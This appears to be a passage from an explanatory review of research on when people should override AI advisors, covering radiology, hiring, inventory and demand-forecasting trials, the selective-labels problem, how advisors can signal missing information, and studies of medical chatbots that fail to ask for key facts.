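For a time, the shortfall seemed to be disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. But a newer analysis of generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found a shortfall again. It used AI agents to find the studies and extract the data, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included a measure of the AI working alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The researchers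 checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

Studies that report large gains often compare people using AI with people working alone, which is the easier comparison. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) does this when it reports that working with AI improved people's results by 16 to 24 percentage points and calls the gain synergy.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues, who last revised their paper in August 2026, did vary what the person knew in their radiology experiment. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists read some cases with the X-ray alone, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. In parts of the experiment, they read the same patient's case with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart.

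The clinical history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This was local information because the AI, an academic model from 2019, used only the image. A cloudy patch on an X-ray, for example, may be fluid, pus or blood. It is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without one.

For each condition, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared their answers with the average opinion of five chest specialists from Mount Sinai hospital in New York. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86 percent.

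Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent. The AI's predictions did not reduce it significantly, with or without the history, even though seeing a prediction brought the radiologists' own probabilities 18 percent closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and reduced it when the AI's predicted probability was in the middle. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident that the patient didn't have the condition less accurate.

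The benefit from clinical history may be slightly exaggerated, because the five specialists had read the same history, which makes a radiologist who has it more likely to agree with them. The results held when the researchers defined the correct answer in several other ways, but these all relied on radiologists' opinions too, and many chest conditions have no definitive test.

### How the radiologists misused the predictions

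Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with a model of how radiologists revise their beliefs. In the version that best fits the data, radiologists treat the AI's reading as evidence independent of their own, even though both come from the same X-ray, an error called correlation neglect. They also give the AI's reading too little weight. On a scale where the ideal is 1, they give it an estimated 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own opinion.

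Giving the AI's prediction too little weight cannot by itself explain why the AI made some diagnoses worse. A radiologist who makes only that mistake still adjusts their assessment in the right direction, though not far enough, so the assessment improves. Correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own information when the two overlap, can lead a radiologist to adjust in the wrong direction.

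Suppose 10 percent of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40 percent, then learns that the AI puts it at 30 percent. Since 30 percent is well above 10, the radiologist treats the prediction as new evidence of the condition. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist's 40 percent rises to about 50. But the AI probably gave 30 percent because of the same shadow, and if it reads shadows better than the radiologist, the radiologist should have lowered the estimate.

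The researchers estimated that a radiologist who made this mistake, treating the AI's prediction as independent, would move in the wrong direction in 22.5 percent of assessments. In those assessments, the AI increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 52.4 percent, the radiologist would move in the right direction but perhaps too far, and the error rose by 0.032. In the remaining 25.1 percent, the radiologist would move in the right direction without going too far, and the error fell by 0.095. Across all assessments, the average error rose by only 0.002. The AI seemed to make no difference because the harm in three-quarters of the assessments cancelled out a benefit that was larger per assessment in the other quarter.

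The radiologists also had input disclosure, since the researchers told them that the AI used only the X-ray. Such disclosure improved forecasts in the demand experiment, where the algorithm used one number and people could adjust for another. Separating the two sources of information is harder for a radiologist. After looking at the X-ray and reading the notes, a radiologist may not know how much of a 40 percent estimate comes from the cough and how much from the shadow that the AI has also seen. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone.

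### Hiring against a test

HR managers also have local information, because they interview applicants. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills and personality, and an algorithm rated them green (best), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone.

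The researchers judged the hires mainly by how long they stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because new workers spent their first weeks in paid training, and half of those who left were gone within 99 days. Among workers who had left, greens stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows stayed 18 days longer than reds. The gaps would probably have been wider if the firms had hired at random, since managers presumably chose the yellows and reds who seemed better than their scores.

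The study counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a worse colour while an applicant with a better one went unhired. It covered 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the test was introduced. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even after the researchers allowed for applicants' scores. If managers had made exceptions only when an interview revealed something useful, those who made more should have ended up with better workers.

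The researchers found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour, a gain for which managers might have accepted shorter stays. They had output figures for about a quarter of the workers.

The data do not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all took jobs elsewhere looks the same as one who turned them down. The researchers tried to allow for this, but they were still comparing managers who chose how often to make exceptions. Their evidence suggests that many exceptions were mistakes but does not show which ones.

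### Which car parts to keep

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes a stronger test, in which a car parts retailer ignored some of its staff's overrides at random. The company's algorithm flagged products that were selling badly so that stores could remove them from the shelves. The company's buyers rejected more than half of the algorithm's recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). In a 12-month trial covering over 30,000 products, some stores followed the buyers' overrides, while others, chosen at random, followed the algorithm.

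The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall, but raised it by more than 23 percent for products new to the market. Most car parts are not new, so the losses on older products outweighed these gains.

An algorithm that forecasts from past sales has little data on a new product, but the buyers often had information about new parts from manufacturers. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts from a dealership, which buys them from the manufacturer. Manufacturers therefore know which new parts are wearing out before any retailer does, and the buyers said in interviews that manufacturers often told them. For a part that had been on sale for years, the algorithm had a long sales history, local car registrations and weather data, so the buyers probably had little to add.

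Buyers who reject more than half of all recommendations are unlikely to have important new information about each one. A high override rate is a reason to check the overrides, though it does not prove they are bad, since the algorithm might be poor.

In a later trial at a car parts chain, 24 merchants could instead change the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*). Letting them do so raised profitability by 4.92 percent compared with using the software alone. New products are unlikely to account for all of the gain, because only 521 of the 17,476 products were in the growth stage, according to the paper's web appendix.

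In this trial the merchants supplied what they knew and the algorithm did the rest, much as in the experiments where people adjusted a forecast only for their private information. That may be why the merchants did better than the buyers who could veto a decision. But the two trials also differed in what the algorithm was deciding, so the design may not fully explain the better result.

A company may gain from giving its staff advice even if they override it too often. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, an aluminium retailer showed salespeople the price that a model of their own past pricing would have set, and let them decide whether to change their quotes. Profits on those quotes were 11 percent higher than in a control group. The model lacked some of what the salespeople knew, but it was more consistent from day to day than they were.

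### Large and small adjustments

Companies that forecast demand often keep both the software's forecast and the planner's revision, so both can be compared with actual demand. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues made this comparison in 2009 for more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, the planners' adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

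*Forecast value added in demand planning*, a later analysis by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of the products. Lowering a forecast usually helped, especially when the change was large, while raising it was again more likely to reduce accuracy.

The size of an adjustment probably matters because planners tend to make large and small adjustments for different reasons. A planner who halves a forecast usually has a reason that colleagues would accept, such as a customer's cancelled order, while one who takes off 3 percent may only be tidying the number. Fildes and Goodwin note that planners adjust forecasts because of news from sales and marketing, but also because the previous forecast was badly wrong or because they are optimistic. The software's data normally includes that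 error already, and optimism isn't information about the product.

*Against Your Better Judgment?*, which reports a survey of 149 forecasters, recommends that organisations limit judgmental adjustments. These results suggest that the kind of limit matters. A maximum size, like the one that worked in Dietvorst's experiments with students' test scores, would block the large adjustments that help most and allow the small ones that often do harm. A minimum size would do the opposite, though planners might then exaggerate small changes to get them through. Asking planners to give a reason for each adjustment avoids both problems.

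### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

Staff can also catch an advisor's errors without being told that anything is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova described an example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). People who answer calls there about possible child abuse or neglect decide which reports the county should investigate. A tool gives them a risk score based on the county's records. For a time, a technical fault caused it to miscalculate some scores.

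The researchers later worked out the correct scores. Staff had been less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records, so a score that didn't fit would have stood out.

This is good evidence that experienced people can override selectively, but only for one kind of error. A score much too low for an alarming call conflicts with a lot of other evidence, but a score that is correct for everything on file and misses one fact may look normal. The study also compared decisions with the corrected score, not with what later happened to the children, so it doesn't show whether staff were right to depart from scores the tool had calculated properly.

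### Overrides whose results nobody sees

An employer who hires a yellow applicant finds out how long that person stays, but not how long the rejected green applicant would have stayed. Economists call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes people can observe. It makes ordinary records a poor guide to whether people override well.

For example, a doctor learns whether a patient has cancer by doing a biopsy, so the doctor's decision whether to do one determines whether the AI's advice gets checked.

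| AI's recommendation | Doctor's decision | Does the doctor soon learn whether the AI was right? |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Biopsy | Yes |
| Biopsy | No biopsy | No |
| No biopsy | Biopsy | Yes |
| No biopsy | No biopsy | No |

Suppose an AI recommends 100 biopsies. The doctor does 60, finds 30 cancers, and overrides the other 40 recommendations. The hospital's records that day don't show how many of those 40 patients have cancer. If only 2 do, the doctor has spared 38 people an unnecessary procedure. If 20 do, the 40 were as likely to have cancer as the patients who had biopsies, and the doctor has missed 20 cancers without reducing the share of biopsies that find nothing.

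The same records can also make the AI look better than it is if the doctor rejected its worst recommendations. Half of the biopsies the doctor carried out found cancer, so the AI appears to be right half the time when it recommends one. But if only 2 of the 40 patients the doctor chose not to biopsy are ill, the true figure is 32 percent. A hospital that relied on the higher figure and stopped letting doctors override the AI would do more unnecessary biopsies than it expected.

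Careful doctors can therefore fail to learn whether the AI is better than they are. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) model someone who supervises a machine through a long series of such decisions. Because the stakes are high, this person does what seems best for each patient and never orders a biopsy just to test the machine. They revise their opinion of the machine whenever they see a result, but they see a result only if they order the biopsy.

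In the model, this person may never learn whether the machine is better, and may keep overriding it regularly without ever ignoring it altogether. They may also wrongly become convinced that it is better. ESMT Berlin (2023) explains in its summary of the research that systematic overriding does not have to come from algorithm aversion, because the setting itself can keep people from learning how good the machine is.

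Forecasters' overrides are easier to check, because sales figures come in whether or not they changed the forecast. But if the bakery manager bakes 80 loaves and sells them all, nobody knows whether customers would have bought 85 or 120. If the manager bakes too many, the unsold loaves can be counted at closing time. A company that records sales rather than demand may therefore overrate its planners' downward adjustments, which could explain some of the advantage those adjustments have in the forecasting studies.

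An organisation can get round the problem by arranging to see some of the missing outcomes. The car parts retailer did so by following the algorithm in randomly chosen stores despite its buyers' objections. Few hospitals would overrule their doctors at random, but a hospital could arrange a second opinion or a follow-up scan for a random sample of the patients whose doctors had rejected the AI's advice. Agarwal and colleagues faced a similar problem, because patients' later records depend on what the first doctor suspected, so they had five specialists read every X-ray.

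### Learning from results

Feedback might help people override better, though the evidence is indirect. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the studies in Vaccaro's 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people made about 30 decisions in a single session and never learned the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

Without feedback, people working with an AI did 0.17 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. With feedback they did 0.12 better, although neither figure is clearly different from zero. People who never see the right answer can't tell a good explanation from one that only sounds good, and the contrast was larger when the AI also explained its advice. In that case, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two without feedback, and 0.30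 better with it.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The result for feedback with explanations also rests on only 24 measurements. In the three studies with data on each decision, people learned to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

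Professional forecasters get constant feedback and still make small adjustments that do harm. Demand varies so much from month to month that a bad 3 percent change often looks like a good one. The effect of a large adjustment is easier to see, particularly if the planner wrote down the reason. A manager who notes "office block closed, minus 40" can check on Saturday whether the office workers stayed away and how many loaves were left, which is much more than the manager could check from a note that Friday "felt slow".

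## How an advisor can report what it does not know

Feedback on Saturday comes too late to change Friday's baking, so the manager would do better with a signal on Thursday evening that the forecast might be missing something. Many AI systems give a confidence score with each recommendation, but the score cannot reflect a fact the system never received.

### Why confidence cannot reveal an unseen fact

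An advisor calculates its confidence from the same inputs as its recommendation. The bakery software's inputs are the same whether or not a pipe has burst across the road, so its forecast and confidence are the same too. Guo and colleagues rely on the same point to prove that explanations add nothing for an ideal decision-maker.

A measure of confidence can be correct on average and still mislead in a particular case. Suppose the software gives a range with each forecast, and actual sales fall inside the range on 90 percent of days. Half the days are ordinary, and on the other half a local fact strongly affects sales. The 90 percent could then be an average of 100 percent on ordinary days and 80 percent on the others. A manager who has just heard about a burst pipe knows that Friday is not an ordinary day, so the chance of a miss is 20 percent, twice the 10 percent that the range implies.

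The gap can be much larger when strong local facts are rare. If they affect only one day in 20, the range could miss on all of those days and still cover 90 percent of days overall, if it covered about 95 percent of the ordinary ones. Widening the range would not solve this, because the software cannot tell the two kinds of day apart and would have to give a vaguer forecast every day.

An advisor's confidence can reflect how much hidden facts usually affect its predictions. If unrecorded office parties make sales erratic every December, the software's past errors will be larger in December, and a well-designed system will give wider forecast ranges that month. The manager then knows to ask around in December, but not whether there is a party this Friday.

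### What other signals can detect

An advisor can help most directly by listing the inputs it used and the relevant ones it did not use. A one-sentence version of this list worked well in the demand-forecasting experiment. The list should cover the current case as well as the system in general, because an input the system normally uses may be blank this time. However, a list can include only gaps that somebody has thought of, and it doesn't show how much each one matters.

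An advisor can report the age of its data to help people judge whether a fact that was once correct may be out of date. A navigation app could show when someone last confirmed that a bridge was open, and a dispatch system could show that a hospital's capacity figure is four hours old. How much the age matters depends on how quickly the fact changes. If changes come at random, once every T hours on average, the chance that a figure recorded t hours ago is out of date is 1 − e^(−t/T). For a hospital whose capacity changes every eight hours on average, a four-hour-old figure has a 39 percent chance of being out of date. For a road that closes once in 50 years on average, a year-old record has a 2 percent chance.

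When an advisor reports how old its information is, it must date the particular fact, not just the source. A map updated yesterday can still show a bridge that collapsed nine years ago. Dates also don't help when the relevant fact, such as a burst pipe, was never in the advisor's data.

Engineers can also build a detector for unfamiliar inputs, which compares each new case with the data the system learned from. If Friday's forecast temperature is 41°C and the bakery has no records of days above 35°C, the software can warn that it has no data on similar days. The same check catches some typing errors, such as a price with an extra zero. Holstein and colleagues mention early experiments in which warnings of this kind seemed promising. But the check would not flag the Friday of the burst pipe, because its date and weather are ordinary.

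Stated confidence is most useful when the known inputs leave the outcome uncertain. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three ways to estimate a language model's confidence. One uses the probabilities of the words in the answer, another asks the model for a number, and the third compares several answers to the same question. All three depend on what the user typed. If a user with a headache doesn't mention the tablets they took, the model may give the same unsuitable advice ten times, and its consistency will look like a reason to trust it.

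An advisor can also abstain when its confidence falls below a set level. This prevents some bad advice, but not when the advisor is confident and wrong. An unexplained refusal doesn't help much, since a manager who gets no forecast still doesn't know what to find out. Abstention works better when it is tied to a specific piece of missing information. For example, a medical system can withhold a recommended dose until someone enters the patient's weight, though only if its designers knew that weight would matter.

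### How often language models admit ignorance

Current language models differ greatly in how readily they admit that they don't know a fact. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, covers subjects such as law, health, business and software. It measures the share of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, among those it failed to answer correctly.

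In results from October and November 2026, that share was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. A model with a rate of 59 percent would give wrong answers to about 18 of the other 30, so about one in five of the answers it gave would be wrong. A model with a rate of 4 percent would give about one wrong answer. GPT-6.2 Astra also has more knowledge than almost any other model, so it has fewer occasions to guess.

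Developers can change how much their models guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that most tests encourage guessing because they reward right answers and don't penalise wrong ones. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate of guessing fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis changed its questions in October, so the later figure of 59 percent does not show that guessing has increased.

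These results concern general facts, not local ones. A test question about a date the model never learned identifies the missing fact, but a request for Friday's forecast contains no hint of the burst pipe. A model could admit every gap in its general knowledge and still give confident advice about a headache without knowing about the tablets.

### Prompts about what the model cannot see

Holstein and colleagues tested whether people make better use of facts a model lacks when the screen lists them. They asked 664 people to predict the prices of 24 houses, given eight facts about each house and a model's prediction. The model lacked three of these facts, namely the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish. Participants learned the true price after each of the first 12 predictions but not after the last 12.

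One group saw no prompt, another saw a single message at the start listing the three missing facts, and a third saw that message plus a reminder with every house.

The repeated reminders made people's predictions follow the model's figure and the three missing facts more closely, especially among people who had spent a lot of time browsing for homes. One of them described starting from the model's prediction and moving it up or down for the facts the model lacked, much like the method that worked well in the demand experiment. An experienced participant who had seen only the opening message instead wrote that the model's predictions were no help, "especially since they were missing information".

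But the reminders did not significantly improve accuracy. On the last 12 houses, people who saw no prompts were closer to the true price than the model by an average of $17,466. People who saw repeated reminders were closer by $20,226, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. People who saw only the opening message were closer by $15,560, and the message increased error among those with less experience. Holstein and colleagues suggest that knowing about the gaps led novices to make harmful adjustments.

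The prompts may have done so little partly because people hardly needed them. With only eight facts to look at and 12 rounds of feedback, all three groups learned to take the bathrooms and the materials rating into account. Prompts might help more when there are dozens of inputs or when people never see the outcome.

The prompts also did not indicate how much each missing fact would have improved the model's accuracy. Adding the materials rating would have raised accuracy by 6.2 percent, while adding the type of heating would have raised it by only 0.8 percent, because the model's other inputs already contained most of the same information. During the practice rounds, the prompts seem to have encouraged novices to use the type of heating anyway, until feedback apparently taught them to stop.

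### Advice only when it is likely to help

An advisor can also withhold advice from people who are likely to do better without it. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked 1,096 people to estimate how likely each of 50 criminal defendants was to break the terms of their pretrial release. After each participant's first estimate for a defendant, a separate program, trained on 6,250 earlier estimates, predicted whether an algorithm's estimate would be closer to the truth. The participant saw the algorithm's estimate only if the program predicted that it would be.

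The program showed advice in 37 percent of cases, and it correctly chose whether to show advice in 74 percent of cases. The table compares the program with four other arrangements, using a measure of influence that is essentially the weight of advice.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average squared error | Influence of the advice when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.281 | – |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.245 | 0.77 |
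| Always | 0.230 | 0.32 |
| When the program predicted it would help | 0.219 | 0.81 |
| Whenever it was in fact closer to the truth | 0.175 | 0.79 |

Selective advice beat constant advice by a small but statistically significant margin. The last row shows how much better people could do with perfect selection, which isn't possible in practice because it requires knowing the outcome in advance.

People gave randomly timed advice almost as much weight as well-chosen advice. Within the random group, people who happened to receive less advice followed it more, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. If rarity makes advice more persuasive even when it is no better, a system that advises only occasionally has to choose well when to do so. People may find it especially hard to resist a rare recommendation made without a relevant local fact.

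Constant advice also led people to imitate the algorithm, which never estimated a risk of zero. People who never saw its estimates chose zero 10.5 percent of the time, and were more accurate than usual when they did. Those who always saw the estimates almost never chose zero, while those who received selective advice still chose it 11 percent of the time. Someone who sees advice in every case may therefore lose some of the independent judgment needed to override it well.

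The program also used the person's own first estimate, which ordinary confidence scores do not. Such an estimate can reflect local information even when nobody enters the fact itself. If the manager enters 80 loaves and the software's forecast is 120, the gap is some evidence that the manager has information the software lacks. A program with records of this manager's past estimates could learn how often such large gaps were justified. Noti and Chen's experiment did not test this, because participants saw the same facts as the algorithm apart from the defendant's race and gender.

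### Showing uncertainty to users

Villavicencio and colleagues tested three displays of a language model's uncertainty on 192 Americans who had degrees but did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, which was wrong on four of them. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The other three each saw one display: a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the most uncertain words. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

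None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62 and 66 percent in all four groups. Shading the words increased agreement with the model from 67 to 73 percent. Agreement rose from 83 to 89 percent when the model was right and from 52 to 57 percent when it was wrong, so people became more willing to accept answers but no better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones.

People checked answers less when they saw a score for each reasoning step. They opened links for 32 percent of questions and searched the web for 25 percent, compared with 56 and 34 percent in the group without a display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer from it, but the people who saw it did not judge answers more accurately. This is worrying when an advisor may lack local information, because people often find that information by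 checking.

More accurate confidence scores might help, since language models are often overconfident when they are wrong, but even an accurate score improves decisions only if people do well on the cases where the model's confidence is low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people sensibly accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions were no better overall, because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI. The same review reports that hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy.

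### Warnings that people stop noticing

A driver who hears collision warnings every evening while parking in their own garage will probably start to ignore them, even when the danger is real. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this problem, known as alert fatigue. The simulated user is always right in familiar situations but only 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar ones. Each piece of unnecessary advice makes the user less likely to follow the next.

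Over 100 decisions, the simulated user was right 91 percent of the time when the system chose when to advise, 85 percent when it always gave advice and 77 percent when it never did. The simulation shows how fatigue could make constant advice less effective, but it can't show how large the effect is in real people. It also assumes the advice is never wrong, which leaves out the main reason for overriding it.

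General warnings, like the ones navigation devices show when switched on, also contain no information about the specific case. Suppose the bakery opens 300 days a year and a local event strongly affects sales on six of them. If every forecast carried a note that local events may affect sales, the note would be relevant on 2 percent of days.

If the software warned on only 20 days and caught four of the six, a fifth of its warnings would be worth acting on, and the likelihood ratio would be about 12. To do this, it would need some trace of the local fact in its data, such as a regular order that had not arrived. It would still miss two of the six days, and on those days the manager might ask fewer questions than before, taking the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong.

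Explanations can also make advice more convincing without helping people judge it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations increased reliance but did not improve joint decisions, and others in which citations increased trust even when the sources gave weak support. Access to sources can still help people spot wrong answers. About half of the results in Vaccaro's 2024 meta-analysis came from systems that explained their advice, and Guo and colleagues note that the explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

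An explanation of the bakery's forecast would probably include mild weather and strong sales on recent Fridays. Reading these true facts might make the manager trust the forecast of 120 loaves more, although they have nothing to do with the office block.

### A message the manager can act on

A warning is more useful if it names the missing fact, gives a way to check it and states which finding should change the decision. Suppose the office block normally sends its order by Thursday afternoon and this week the order hasn't come. The software could print:

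> The recommendation for Friday is 120 loaves, including about 40 for the office block across the road, whose usual order has not arrived. The software has no information on whether the offices will be open. Phone their reception before 6 p.m., and if they will be closed, bake 80.

To write this message, the developers would only need to know that the offices buy a third of the bread; they would not have to anticipate burst pipes. The same phone call would uncover a strike or an extra day's holiday. The message also gives the size of the effect, which people had to guess with the prompts about house prices.

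The manager is less likely to stop reading a message that appears only when the order is late. But if the pipe bursts after the order has arrived, the manager will get no message and will have to hear about it from a customer.

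## How an advisor can ask for the missing facts

The bakery software can print a message about a late order only because its developers knew that the office block mattered. An advisor that can hold a conversation could ask whether anything is different about this Friday. If the manager replies that the offices will be closed, the advisor can lower its forecast to 80, and the manager no longer needs to override it because of the closure.

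This can fail if the user does not know which facts matter, the model does not ask for them, or the answer does not change the advice when it should.

### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people get medical advice from language models. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain written scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden severe headache at the cinema, and asked them to respond as if each were happening to them at home.

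Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible. Participants chose one of five courses of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers accepted a participant's list of conditions if at least one was also on the doctors' list.

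Participants either used one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, assigned at random, or joined a control group that could use anything they normally used at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

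| | Model alone: right course of action | Model alone: named a relevant condition | Model with a participant: mentioned a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

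Much of the accuracy was lost before the model gave its advice. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only 69 percent of the time in conversation. Even more was lost afterwards, because participants often left the right condition out of their final answer although the model had mentioned it. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were right. Participants were right about 39 percent of the conditions they listed, little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Better questions could directly improve the model's suggestions, and if they let the model offer a shorter list, they might also help participants choose the right condition.

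The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two others told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one added that the headache came on suddenly, which is a typical sign of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o sent that person to emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, since the messages were so similar, and a severe headache with a stiff neck should have been alarming enough. But asking how the headache began might have prevented the mistake.

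The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have typed less than a frightened patient would. But they had the symptoms in writing, while a real patient has to notice them.

All three models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with people and current models. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), which also used simulated scenarios and online participants, found that widely used models had weaknesses in structuring conversations, which were more apparent in longer ones. Simulated patients are a poor substitute for a new trial. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did, and its results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

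### Questions that come late or never

Newer models still often give advice before asking for the facts that advice depends on. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on four invented patients (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). Each patient began with a vague message, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model recommended self-care before the patient had answered any questions.

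One patient was vomiting and blamed food poisoning, but also had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection. Together, these can indicate ketoacidosis, which can be fatal. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. In the next test, a simulated patient gave medical facts only when asked. The diabetes came up in one run out of three before a scripted remark revealed the missed insulin. After that remark, every model recognised the danger, so they had the medical knowledge but had not asked for the facts they needed to apply it.

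An instruction to ask the most urgent questions first stopped the premature advice in all 12 first replies. Even with this instruction, the diabetes did not come up in any of three further runs. The models did better with a patient whose sore calf might have been a sign of a blood clot, and learned about the patient's recent long car journey in all six runs. Four patients and one run per condition are too few to establish how often models miss such facts.

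Where the question appears also matters. Hua and colleagues sent the vomiting patient's first message to GPT-5.5 Instant, a version of ChatGPT. Its reply included a question about major medical conditions, but only after long advice about sipping water and eating toast. A patient who felt too ill to read to the end would not have seen the question.

Google researchers Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) observed the same problem in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, when they interviewed people using several experimental chatbots to ask about their own health. One chatbot gave long answers with questions in the middle or at the end, and only one person in ten answered a question directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them as rhetorical. When a chatbot asked only questions for the first four turns, all ten people answered, and eight preferred it to a version that gave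 advice immediately.

### Answers that don't improve the advice

Even when a model obtains a relevant fact, its advice may not improve. In two of the 30 Oxford conversations, the model was right at first but added wrong suggestions after the participant gave more details. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) concludes that models assessing a patient step by step keep relying on the original complaint and fail to incorporate later evidence.

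Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether a model benefits from choosing its own question. They showed models between a quarter and all of the facts about 50 artificial patients. The model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. When Qwen 3.8 27B asked for a fact, they compared giving it that fact with giving it a random one from the same patient's record. Qwen then made a diagnosis 68 percent of the time with the fact it chose and 57 percent with the random one, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the fact did not reliably lead to more correct diagnoses either.

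Qwen also asked for more information in half of the cases where it had seen the entire record, compared with 6 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. None of the models had been told that the record was complete, so asking was understandable, but a patient would have had nothing to add.

Telling the advisor a fact therefore doesn't guarantee that its advice takes the fact into account. If the manager reports that the offices are closed and the software still recommends 120 loaves, the manager has as much reason to override as before.

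### How researchers score asking

Most tests of how well a model asks for missing facts start with a complete problem and hide part of it. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) uses exam questions that each describe a patient. The model being tested is first told only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. It can then question a second model, which has the full record, before choosing an answer. Its score depends on whether the answer is correct and how many questions it asked.

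In early tests, models such as GPT-4 asked questions only when the researchers gave them the option. Prompting them to ask lowered accuracy by 11.3 percent compared with answering immediately from the same few facts. Accuracy rose by 22.3 percent with better estimates of the model's confidence, which determined when it asked, but remained 10.3 percent below the models' accuracy with all the facts.

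*QuestBench* (2025) gives models problems that each lack one necessary fact and scores whether they pick the question that would supply it. The best models of late 2024 and early 2025 picked the right question for more than 90 percent of school mathematics problems but only about half of the logic and planning problems.

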